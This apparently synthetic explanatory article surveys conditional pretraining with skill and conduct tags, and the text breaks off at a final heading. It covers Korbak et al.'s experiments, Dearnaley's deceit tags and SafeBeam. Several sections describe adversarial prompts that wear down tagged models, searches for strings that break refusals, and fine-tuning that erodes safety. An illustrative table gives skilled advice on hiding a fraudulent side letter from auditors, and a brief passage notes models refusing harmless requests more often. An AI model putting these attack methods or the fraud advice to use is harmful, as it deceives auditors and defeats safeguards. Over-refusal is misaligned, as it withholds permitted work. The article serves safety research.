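# Conditional pretraining on joint skill and conduct tags

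## Tags for skill and tags for conduct, and the case for combining them

Conditional pretraining trains a language model, a program that predicts text, on labeled text so that a user can later ask for text with a particular label. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to continue documents from an enormous collection, many of them from the web. Ordinarily these documents have no labels for who wrote them or how good they are. In conditional pretraining, the developer adds such labels, often to individual passages.

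A label can record how much skill a passage shows, or whether it respects norms such as honesty. A developer who attached both kinds of label could ask the model for text that is both highly skilled and well-behaved. The developer would hope that the model then acts as a capable character who also shows restraint. Whether training data can support that request depends on what a model learns from the data.

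### Imitating everyone at once

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. Training therefore favours whatever people wrote, whether or not they were competent or honest.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this consequence with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each by a single unnamed writer, and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first type of writer, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type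 of writer from the network's internal state halfway through an article 98% of the time. The network had therefore learned to continue each article in the manner of whichever type the opening suggested, rather than as an average of all three. Andreas could also select the type. When the network's starting state was set to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

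Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly describes full-sized models as able to simulate a wide range of real people and fictional characters from their training data.

If nothing in the context favours one author over another, the model should imitate good and bad authors in roughly the proportions found in its training data. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) argues that a capable model trained on text that is 99% good and 1% bad should behave well around 99% of the time and badly around 1%. His *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) makes a similar point about skill, describing even a very large model as being trained to predict "IQ 50–150 humans". Dearnaley bases both claims on how the training objective works, not on measurements.

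*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early programming model, wrote buggier code when the code before it contained subtle bugs, even when instructed to write correct code. Codex was capable of better code, since it produced it after a clean opening. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models wrote more correct code overall, but that the gap in performance between clean and buggy openings widened as models grew. It suggests that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so models that imitate the data better reproduce this pattern more faithfully.

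In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the code leading up to lines that had once contained bugs in real projects. On average, a model completed about 151 of those lines correctly and wrote a bug in about 149. About 44% of the bugs exactly matched the historical ones. This much exact copying suggests the models were partly recalling particular files rather than only imitating careless programmers in general, but the flaw comes from the data in either case.

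Models also learn misconduct from their training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments and private personal information among the things that models imitate from internet text. Changing the data can change how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had only been pretrained chose the misaligned action (the one at odds with what their developers want) 45% of the time on one set of questions, and 9% of the time when the researchers had added synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well to the training data.

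### What a tag does

A tag, or control token, is a marker placed before a passage in training to indicate a property of that passage. Each tagged passage is called a segment, and is usually a sentence, a line of code or a short block. Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on tagged text, from which the model learns what sort of text follows each tag. At generation, the user or developer supplies the tag. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for such things as the website they came from.

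Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Write $y$ for the next token, $c$ for the text so far, and $W$ and $R$ for the two sources. A model without tags predicts

$$P(y \mid c) = P(W \mid c)\,P(y \mid c, W) + P(R \mid c)\,P(y \mid c, R).$$

The factors $P(W \mid c)$ and $P(R \mid c)$ are the model's estimates, based on the text so far, of how likely the source is to be Wikipedia or Reddit. Whoever writes that text controls these estimates, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue as if the source were Reddit. When a tag names the source as Wikipedia, the model predicts $P(y \mid c, W)$, which doesn't depend on these estimates.

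In Korbak and colleagues' version, an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code. Segments that reach a threshold score get a "good" marker in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" marker. The model trains on the whole sequence, including the markers, and generation starts from the "good" marker.

A tag is a conduct tag when its score measures adherence to norms, such as being non-toxic, harmless or honest. A more recent conduct tag, used in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), marks potentially unsafe content. The paper's generation procedure selects continuations that make this marker unlikely to appear.

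A skill tag marks competence or quality. Chess has the cleanest examples because every rated player has a numerical rating. The chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) trains on games that begin with both players' ratings. Few games exist for any exact rating, so the model represents each rating as a blend of two learned tokens, one "weak" and one "strong". For a rating of $k$, the weak token gets the weight $(3000-k)/2500$ and the strong token gets the rest, so a rating of 1750 is an even mixture.

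*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied another such model, Maia-2, on more than a million positions where raising the rating, with the board unchanged, switches its choice from a blunder to the best move. On these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time with a rating below 1200 and 89% of the time with one between 1800 and 1999. The researchers selected the positions for this reversal, so the figures illustrate what a skill tag can do but don't measure how often it matters in ordinary play.

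### Why not filter, or just ask?

Filtering, which removes badly rated text from the training data, is simpler than tagging but loses information. The version that Korbak and colleagues tested removes any document whose average score falls below a threshold, so it discards the good sentences in those documents and keeps the bad sentences in mostly good ones. A model that has never been trained on a fraudulent invoice may also be poor at spotting one. Tagging keeps the invoice in the data and marks it as bad, but the model then retains the ability to write fraudulent invoices, and someone can elicit it by prompting with the bad tag.

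Prompting means describing the wanted behaviour in plain language when using the model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that instructions alone often lead to ambiguity or inconsistent output. One reason, which follows from the formula above, is that an instruction is just more text from which the model has to estimate what kind of document it is in. For example, a page that opens by praising an adviser's honesty may be the first page of a novel about an embezzler. Later text can also change the estimate, including text written to do so (a "jailbreak"). A tag has a narrower meaning because, throughout training, it appeared only before segments that the scorer had rated a certain way. The surrounding text can still influence the model despite the tag, and Castillo and colleagues feed their labels in through a separate channel that the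 text cannot alter.

### Four cells

Give every segment both a skill tag and a conduct tag, each with two values, and the training data fall into four groups. A cell is the set of all training segments that share one combination of tags. Suppose a finance director asks, "How can we raise the profit we report this quarter?" Each cell might hold an answer like one of these:

| | Well-behaved | Badly behaved |
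|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | "You've finished the Hartley contract but still carry the fee as deferred revenue. The rules let you recognise it now. Past that, the profit is what it is." | "Ship the spare stock to a distributor and book it as sold. Put their right to return it in a side letter, and keep the letter away from the auditors." |
| **Unskilled** | "Take out a bank loan and count it as income. Tell the auditors, so that it's all in the open." | "Type a bigger number in the profit line and don't mention it to anyone." |

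The bank-loan answer is honest but wrong, because a loan is a debt, not income. The side-letter answer would take a good knowledge of accounting to write, but it describes a fraud.

With the cells laid out, the reason for wanting both tags is mostly arithmetic. Take some invented numbers: of 100 such answers in the data, 10 are skilled and honest, 5 skilled and dishonest, 60 unskilled and honest, and 25 unskilled and dishonest. A model that copies the mixture gives dishonest advice 30% of the time. Set only the skill tag to high, and it draws on the 15 skilled answers, 5 of which are dishonest, so the share of dishonest advice rises slightly, to a third. Set only the conduct tag to good, and it draws on 70 honest answers, of which one in seven is any use. Joint conditioning sets both tags at the same time, so that the model predicts

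$$P(y \mid c,\ \text{skill}=\text{high},\ \text{conduct}=\text{good}),$$

and only the 10 answers in the top left cell fit the description. They are also the only direct examples the model has of what the user wants, a tenth of the data here and possibly far less in a real corpus.

### Dearnaley's proposal

Both sorts of tag appear together in a post that Dearnaley published in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The post, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, responds to Korbak and colleagues' finding that a good-or-bad tag sharply reduced undesirable output in small models. ("P(DOOM)" is slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

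Dearnaley wants to replace the single good-or-bad tag with separate tags for deceit, powerseeking, criminality and psychopathy. A classifier would tag each sentence in the training data in which the writer or speaker deceives or advocates deceit, but not sentences that warn against it. He thinks this is much easier than catching a superintelligent AI in a lie, because the training text was written in the past by people who cannot adapt to the classifier. During generation, the developer sets the probability of the deceit tag to zero so that the model can never begin a deceitful passage. The developer can also monitor the tag's probability just before it is set to zero, because a rise during a conversation means that something is drawing the model towards deceit.

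The post proposes skill tags in a postscript for readers who care only about what AI can do. Developers could label each document with the writer's estimated IQ and education, and with whether the text was heavily edited. For fiction, the label would use the lower of the author's IQ and the character's. A user of some much larger future model could then ask for edited text by a postdoctoral writer in the IQ band 145–160, or perhaps 175–180 if the model extrapolates well. The post puts skill and conduct tags in one scheme, but this sample request has no conduct tag, and the post never writes out a request that combines the two, though the scheme would allow it.

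Dearnaley acknowledges a difficulty with tagging for conduct. He describes aligned behaviour as roughly what a rational agent would do if its only motives were benevolence and a selfless love of all humanity. He writes that consistently behaving this way is "entirely out-of-distribution behavior for humans", meaning that the training data contain few or no examples of it.

He replies that aligned behaviour is "really common from humans" when text is labelled sentence by sentence, even though almost no human is fully aligned. People at work act for the good of their employer most of the day, and a single sentence rarely shows that they do it for pay. The data lack anyone who keeps acting this way for total strangers with their own life at stake. Given enough text that marks where people act well and where they stop, he doesn't expect a model to find it hard to extrapolate to "Basically, just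 don't stop, no matter what."

The reply mostly shifts the difficulty to the model's generalisation. A tag records that a sentence is decent, but not what its writer would do under pressure, so the steadiness has to come from generalisation. The IQ band of 175–180 also depends on it. A request for high enough skill or steady enough conduct goes beyond what people have written, and the post doesn't discuss what happens when a user pushes both that far.

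Dearnaley later moved to a simpler design. In the 2024 post he suggests synthetic training data in which a dedicated tag encloses everything an aligned AI says or does, instead of a separate tag for each vice. In *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026) he welcomes Anthropic's adoption of a related method, training on documents that show an AI acting well in hard situations. Anthropic's account lists fine-tuning on synthetic documents, supervised examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but doesn't mention tags.

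### The argument in four premises

Anyone who expects joint skill and conduct tags to produce a capable and restrained character relies on four premises, though Dearnaley doesn't set them out this way.

1. The labels measure what they name. The skill tag picks out skilled text and the conduct tag picks out well-behaved text, rather than something that merely tends to accompany them, such as length or a polite tone.
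2. Each tag works alone. Asking for high skill makes the output more skilled, and asking for good conduct makes it better behaved.
3. The two effects combine when both are set. The output is about as skilled as with the high skill tag alone, and about as well-behaved as with the good conduct tag alone.
4. The result is a disposition that holds in new situations, including ones that no writer in the training data ever faced.

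The third premise does not follow from the second. A model might have learned about skill mostly from ruthless experts and about good conduct mostly from kindly amateurs, and so be poor at writing text that shows both. There is reason to expect better, because each tag appears across the whole corpus. The honest advice about the bank loan helps to teach the model what the conduct tag means, and the side letter helps to teach it what the skill tag means. A model that has separated the two meanings could combine them even if the top left cell has few documents.

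The fourth premise is about character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across the documents of one speaker. Someone with a single persona may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends, but their values stay the same, so their persona and situation together predict what they will do. A per-sentence tag doesn't build in this persistence. The premise holds only if a model that gives the Hartley answer on an ordinary day also refuses the side letter when the company is about to fail and the director has found an argument that no accountant in the training data has heard.

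## Conduct tags in pretraining and the results with human-feedback scores

Much of the later work on conduct tags builds on experiments that Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. They trained small models from scratch with a good-or-bad tag on almost every sentence or line of code, then compared them with ordinary models and with models that used the same scores in other ways. The experiments test whether a tag works on its own, and they also show that a label can match only loosely what it names.

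### From a score to a tag

Call the segments of a document $x^1, \dots, x^n$, the scorer's rating of a segment $R(x^i)$, and the threshold $t$. The tag $c^i$ is "good" if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and "bad" if not, and training maximises the log-probability of the tagged document:

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log \pi(c^i \mid h^i) + \log \pi(x^i \mid h^i, c^i)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $h^i$ is all the tags and text before segment $i$. The term for $x^i$ teaches the model what text follows each tag. The term for $c^i$ teaches it to predict the tag, that is, to guess from the text so far whether the next segment will be acceptable.

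A model that can predict tags can also produce them, so after starting from "good" it might write a polite sentence, then a "bad" tag, then abuse. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of "bad" to zero during generation. For toxicity and personal information, they also blocked any further "good" tags, so the opening tag applied to the whole sample. For Python style, they let the model write "good" before each new line and deleted those tags afterwards.

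Tagging each segment worked substantially better than the older practice of tagging whole documents. Leaving a random 1% of segments untagged slightly improved capability and barely worsened conduct. The capability gain may arise because a model trained only on tagged text handles untagged text poorly.

### Other uses of the same score

The alternatives to conditional training use the scores to change what the model imitates, and provide no tag to set at generation. Filtering drops some documents and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual, but on bad ones it trains the model to make each token less probable by replacing $\log \pi$ with $\alpha \log(1-\pi)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

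Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to training by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$, so better segments count for more, to a degree set by $\beta$. In the toxicity task, $R$ ran from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so the most toxic sentence still counted $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, as much as a clean one. This may be why the method improved conduct only slightly.

Before weighting the text, advantage-weighted regression subtracts the score the model expected in that context from the actual score. A mildly rude sentence would then count for more in a page of insults than in an encyclopedia article. In practice, the method did about as poorly as reward weighting.

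### Three tasks and three labels

Every model had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), less than a thousandth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For two tasks, the tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public text collection, and for the third, from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

In the toxicity task, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. In the personal-information task, a detector counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers per character. In the coding task, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, also per character.

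Toxicity and personal information labels measure conduct. Compliance with a style guide is a shallow label for quality, since code can follow the guide and still be wrong. Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for each task, so no model was trained with both a quality tag and a conduct tag. Their results can support the premise that each tag works alone, but they can't show whether the effects combine.

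Some labels matched their names better than others. The personal-information detector also counted the names of people, places and organisations, and a single detected item was enough to give a segment the bad tag. A harmless sentence about Napoleon in Moscow would therefore be tagged bad. The good tag in that task was closer to a sign that a segment named no people or places than a sign that it respected privacy.

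The evaluation couldn't reveal such a mismatch. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and graded them with the same scorer that had supplied the tags, so a model that had learned the scorer's mistakes would get full credit for repeating them.

### How much the tag changed

The tag cut the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 for the ordinary model to 0.0011 for the tagged one. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further.

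To weigh conduct against capability, the researchers also measured how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3 (or of Codex, for code). On toxicity, conditional training beat every other method on both conduct and capability. On the other two tasks, no other method beat it on both, though filtering produced tidier Python.

A label that doesn't come from a toxicity scorer can still lower toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* used the same sampling set-up with a model trained on documents labelled with their web addresses. Prompting this model with English Wikipedia's address made its output significantly less toxic. Wikipedia's writers are generally civil and well informed, so an address like this mixes conduct with skill, and its effect can't be attributed to either alone.

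### The cost to capability

The clearest figures on any loss of ability come from GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model by training it further on examples of each task, then averaged the scores.

| Method | What it does with badly rated text | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
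|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Imitates it | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Imitates it after a "bad" tag | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Drops low-scoring documents | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Makes it less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | Counts it for less, given the context | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | Counts it for less | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The gap between ordinary and conditional training was within the variation from run to run. Conditional training scored slightly higher than ordinary training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. At this scale, then, training with a conduct tag hardly reduced performance.

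The style tag did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether code works rather than how it looks. Ordinary training beat nearly every method that used the scores. Only filtering closed the gap, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either weighting method.

The one quality label in the study made code tidier but less likely to work. The test procedure may explain some of the loss. On HumanEval, the researchers blocked both tags after the opening, so the model had to write whole programs without the markers that had stood before 99% of the lines in its training data. This can't be the full explanation, because the weighting methods use no tags and also fell short. A simpler explanation is that a style checker doesn't measure programming skill, and training towards its score somewhat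 reduces that skill.

### Prompts designed to defeat the tag

Unprompted samples are weak evidence of how a model responds to someone who wants bad output. Korbak and colleagues simulated such a person with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In each round, InstructGPT received four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from those that had drawn out the worst text, and wrote 20 more like them. The target model completed each prompt 512 times, with the "good" tag placed before the prompt. The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

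After ten rounds, the tagged models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. But their scores kept worsening and didn't clearly level off, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would get under a longer attack. On toxicity, unlikelihood training resisted the attacks much better than tagging did.

Results for the most effective single prompts are more mixed than the averages. The worst toxicity prompt for the ordinary model drew replies with an average score of 0.96, against 0.16 for the tagged model. For personal information, the tagged model did worse, with 0.058 detected items per character against 0.036 for the ordinary model. The prompts behind this result were lists of made-up addresses in the style of "name@aol.com, name2@aol.com". The model was probably just extending the list, which leaks nobody's address. Still, the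 pattern in the text was strong enough to outweigh the good tag at the front. One response to this weakness is to put tags in a separate channel that the text cannot reach.

### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model in the ordinary way and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues compared this with tagging throughout. They took ordinary models that had trained on half or nine-tenths of their data and trained them with scores on the rest. The full data was 3.32 billion tokens, so the longer runs with scores covered 1.66 billion and the shorter ones about 330 million, though the paper gives the shorter figure as 300 million, 330 million and 3.3 billion in different places.

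Tagging from the start gave the best results on every task. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout reached 0.0013 detected items per character, or one in about 770 characters. The best models tagged only from later in training reached 0.0018 after the longer run and 0.0023 after the shorter one. The paper describes the advantage over the shorter run as two to three times, but these figures give about 1.8. The difference was more striking under attack, where the model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as the later-tagged model was after one.

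It is less clear that the early start caused the advantage. The model with tags throughout was trained on ten times as much scored text as the shorter run, so the advantage could have come from the amount of scored text. The models that started late also had to learn two new tokens, which lowered their performance for the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run. The researchers left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because their attempts at it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't show how tagging compares with the reinforcement learning that developers now use.

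### Tags in a large model

Google used control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results on toxicity, and Google describes the model as having "built-in control over toxic generation". If tagging a fraction is enough, developers can skip scoring most of the corpus. PaLM 2 shows that the method was practical at scale, but neither account reports how it affected the model's other abilities.

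### A tag for harmful text only

Maini and colleagues worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times the size of Korbak and colleagues', and changed the design of the tag. A classifier scored each passage for harm from 0 to 5, and only harmful passages received a marker for potentially unsafe content. The researchers inserted the marker at random positions making up about 5% of the passage's length, rather than in front of the passage. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

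The marker can appear anywhere in harmful text and never appears in safe text, so the probability the model assigns to it at any point estimates whether the current text is harmful. The generation procedure, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations and extends each with several possible next tokens. For each extended candidate, it computes the probability that the marker comes next. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities, then keeps the most likely candidates from the rest. Dearnaley's suggestion to watch for a sudden rise in a deceit tag's probability uses the same principle, but SafeBeam acts on the probability automatically.

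SafeBeam's cutoff is relative, so it always discards half the candidates, even if all of them are harmless or all of them are harmful.

Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded at three stages: after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included examples of refusal, and after further training on school mathematics problems. The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, but such training is known to weaken a model's refusals.

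| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After safety tuning, all three models looked almost perfectly safe, but a little further training on mathematics undid most of that improvement in the standard model. The model with SafeBeam lost much less. These results bear on whether a tag can select a lasting disposition, since a disposition that disappears after a little training on mathematics was not very deep.

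The improvement did not come from the tag alone. "Safety pretraining" also included harmful web pages rewritten to explain their dangers, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and material for moral education. These changes to the data lowered the final figure from 38.8% to 23.0%, and SafeBeam lowered it further to 8.3%. The paper reports no figure for the tag's effect in pretraining on otherwise ordinary data.

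A comparison of early and late tagging has the same problem. After the mathematics training, success was about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for a model with tags only in instruction tuning. But the late-tagged model had standard pretraining, and the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, so the two models probably differed in much more than when the tags were introduced.

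The average capability score over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for raw data and 42.9% with all the rewritten and added material, although the score on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The comparison did not include a tagged model or SafeBeam, so it doesn't show how either affects capability. SafeBeam discards half its options, which could plausibly hurt performance on a hard problem.

### When to introduce the tag

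In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the same measures started. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Some had the full set of measures from the beginning. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and then the measures were added. A last group trained only on safe text to the end, which amounts to filtering.

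The best time to introduce the tags depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, introducing them 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and models that saw only safe text were the least safe. With SafeBeam, introducing them from the beginning was generally best. The researchers suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and that longer exposure strengthens this link. Consistent with this, measurements inside the models showed that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly in those trained with tags from the beginning.

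The one exception was an attack in which an algorithm searched for character strings that would break a particular model's refusals. SafeBeam protected models much better against this attack when tagging had a delayed start than when tags were present from the outset. A developer therefore needs some idea of the attack before choosing when to start tagging.

Capability did not suffer from an early start. The averages over seven benchmarks were:

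| Measures begin after | Average score | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the trivia questions. The models with an early start had seen rewritten versions of pages that the safe-only models never saw in any form, so they may have learned more facts. That would be a benefit of keeping the content rather than of tagging it. Sam and colleagues tested the measures with and without tags, but never tested tags alone.

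With SafeBeam, models with an early start refused harmless requests somewhat more often, though the answers they did give were more often useful. Some of these refusals happened because the model produced the harm marker, which ended the reply.

### Tagging compared with filtering

Filtering is still common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model made safer by removing harmful content before pretraining and by safety training afterwards. Experiments support the worry that a filtered model is poor at recognising the kind of content that was removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. Filtering for quality improved performance, even though it removed more than a tenth of the data. A developer may therefore lose much more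 by discarding toxic text than by discarding low-quality text.

Maini and colleagues saw a similar effect in behaviour. When they trained only on the passages with a harm score of zero, the success rate of harmful requests after the mathematics training rose from 38.8% to 43.8%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked for the mechanism. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an often abusive forum, to make up as much as a quarter of the data. Models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text unprompted, but also represented toxicity more distinctly internally. When the researchers steered the models' internal states away from toxicity during generation, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan posts produced less toxic text than a model trained only on the clean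 text and steered the same way. Beyond a certain share, the benefit shrank.

Li and colleagues also report a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than they got from MEDA and INST, which annotate each sentence of the pretraining data with its toxicity. Their finding supports keeping bad text in the corpus, but not necessarily tagging it.

Filtering works well for some purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats, and models trained on the remaining text stayed ignorant of the subject even when people tampered with them. The paper suggests that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge but does much less against propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which take no special knowledge. Conduct tags mostly record propensities. The side letter in the accounting example requires both the knowledge of how to hide a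 right of return, which a filter might remove, and the readiness to offer it to a client.

The size of the deleted pieces also matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models were easier to train to refuse questions about a forbidden subject if the filter had removed single tokens rather than whole documents. The subject was a body of knowledge such as medicine, and refusing only required a model to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because abusive writing mostly uses words that also occur in decent text.

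Tagging has its own drawback, since the model can still write the bad text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, note that this matters most when a model's weights are public, because anyone can then tamper with the tags. Their alternative leaves toxic passages in the document but doesn't train the model to predict them. For example, when a document contains an insult followed by a civil reply, the model learns to predict the reply with the insult as context, but isn't trained to produce the insult.

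Wang and colleagues tried this during the last 4 billion tokens of training for a one-billion-parameter model, with toxic Reddit posts mixed in. The model recognised toxicity better and produced less of it than a model trained in the ordinary way on the same posts, and it predicted general text no worse. Unlikelihood training, which penalises the toxic words, made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. The researchers didn't compare their model with one trained on tags, so the results don't establish that skipping works better than tagging.

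Skipping also leaves the user with no setting to adjust. This doesn't matter for conduct if nobody should ever ask for bad conduct, but it suits skill poorly, since a chess tutor may well want a model that plays like a beginner. A developer could combine the two techniques by skipping the training signal on badly behaved text and tagging the rest for skill. The model would then process examples of skilled fraud as context without being trained to produce them, and a request for high skill would need no conduct tag.

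## Skill tags and conditioning on quality

A model trained on mixed data has learned from good work as well as bad, and a high skill tag shifts its output towards the good work. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a passage $y$ that might follow the context $c$,

$$P(y \mid c, \text{high}) = P(y \mid c)\,\frac{P(\text{high} \mid y, c)}{P(\text{high} \mid c)}.$$

The first factor is the passage's probability without the tag. The fraction is how many times more likely than average the passage is to have the high label. If 10% of all answers to a question have the label, but 80% of answers that use a certain method do, the tag makes that method eight times as common.

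Someone who asks for high skill may want work as good as the best in the data, a blend of strengths that no single author had, or work beyond anything in the data. Re-weighting explains how a tag can produce work as good as the best in the data, but not how it could go further, because a passage that nobody would write has a probability of zero and stays at zero after re-weighting.

### Blending many authors

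Models can blend their sources without any tag. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games between players below a rating cap, without giving the models any ratings. Models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to pick the most probable next token, and at a very low temperature it almost always does. Weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on the sound move, so the most popular move tends to be better than a typical player's choice.

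Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where all the experts face the same positions and contribute equally. In that setting, a model that samples from the unaltered mixture earns the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Even at a low temperature, the model with a cap of 1500 didn't beat its cap, which the researchers link to less diverse data. Tags and a low temperature could work together, since a tag selects which players to imitate and a low temperature removes some of those players' individual mistakes.

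*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways a model can outperform every one of its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can follow the lawyers on law and the cryptographers on cryptography. It may also chain facts known to different experts to answer a question that none of them could. Chaining comes closest to going beyond the data because no document contains the answer, although the documents do contain all the facts it combines.

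Removing errors can have a large effect when the errors are independent. In one of Abreu and colleagues' simulations, 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right, and a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real authors often share misconceptions, and the most popular answer is then wrong.

### Introspective Training

Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested skill tags in *Introspective X Training*, using much larger models than the early work on conduct tags did. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. It then gave an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers tagged whole documents rather than sentences, placing either the critique or a five-level label, from "low" to "high", in front of each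 document.

They trained models with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, and labelled only certain mathematics and code documents, which made up about 22% of the training text. The average score on eight benchmarks was 43.1 with ordinary training and 48.7 with labels. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 32.8 to 37.7 on the programming problems in HumanEval. General knowledge improved less, and the score on one set of science questions fell by two points.

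A further experiment shows how much of the gain depends on setting the tag at use. The researchers took a model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens and continued its training on the same mixture, with and without labels. They then tried each label in turn:

| Training | Label at use | Average of eight benchmarks | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 46.8 | 29.7 | 37.2 |
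| With labels | None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 37.3 |
| With labels | Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 38.4 |
| With labels | Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 46.5 |
| With labels | Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.8 |
| With labels | Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| With labels | High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 42.8 |

Training with labels let users select the model's better work but did not make it more capable in general, since it was no better than the ordinary model when used without a label. By contrast, training with web addresses in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* was up to 33% more efficient. This gain held even when the model was used without an address, because the last stretch of training omitted the addresses.

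Leaving out the label can also lower performance. In a run on code alone, the model trained with labels but used without one scored 40.1 on MBPP, a second set of programming problems, against 49.6 for ordinary training. This may be because training with labels can impair a model's ability to infer hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* suggests.

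Cui and colleagues chose the best label by its score on the benchmarks themselves, which slightly overstates the method's gain. Simply setting the label to "high" would still have added 4.9 points.

The same caution applies more strongly to the critiques, because the researchers picked the best of 50. The critiques raised the average to 55.7, compared with 53.1 for word labels, but the ordinary model's average also rose, from 46.8 to 49.6, when it was given the same choice. With selection, critiques gained 6.1 points over the ordinary model, slightly less than the 6.3 points word labels gained without it.

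### What the high label selected

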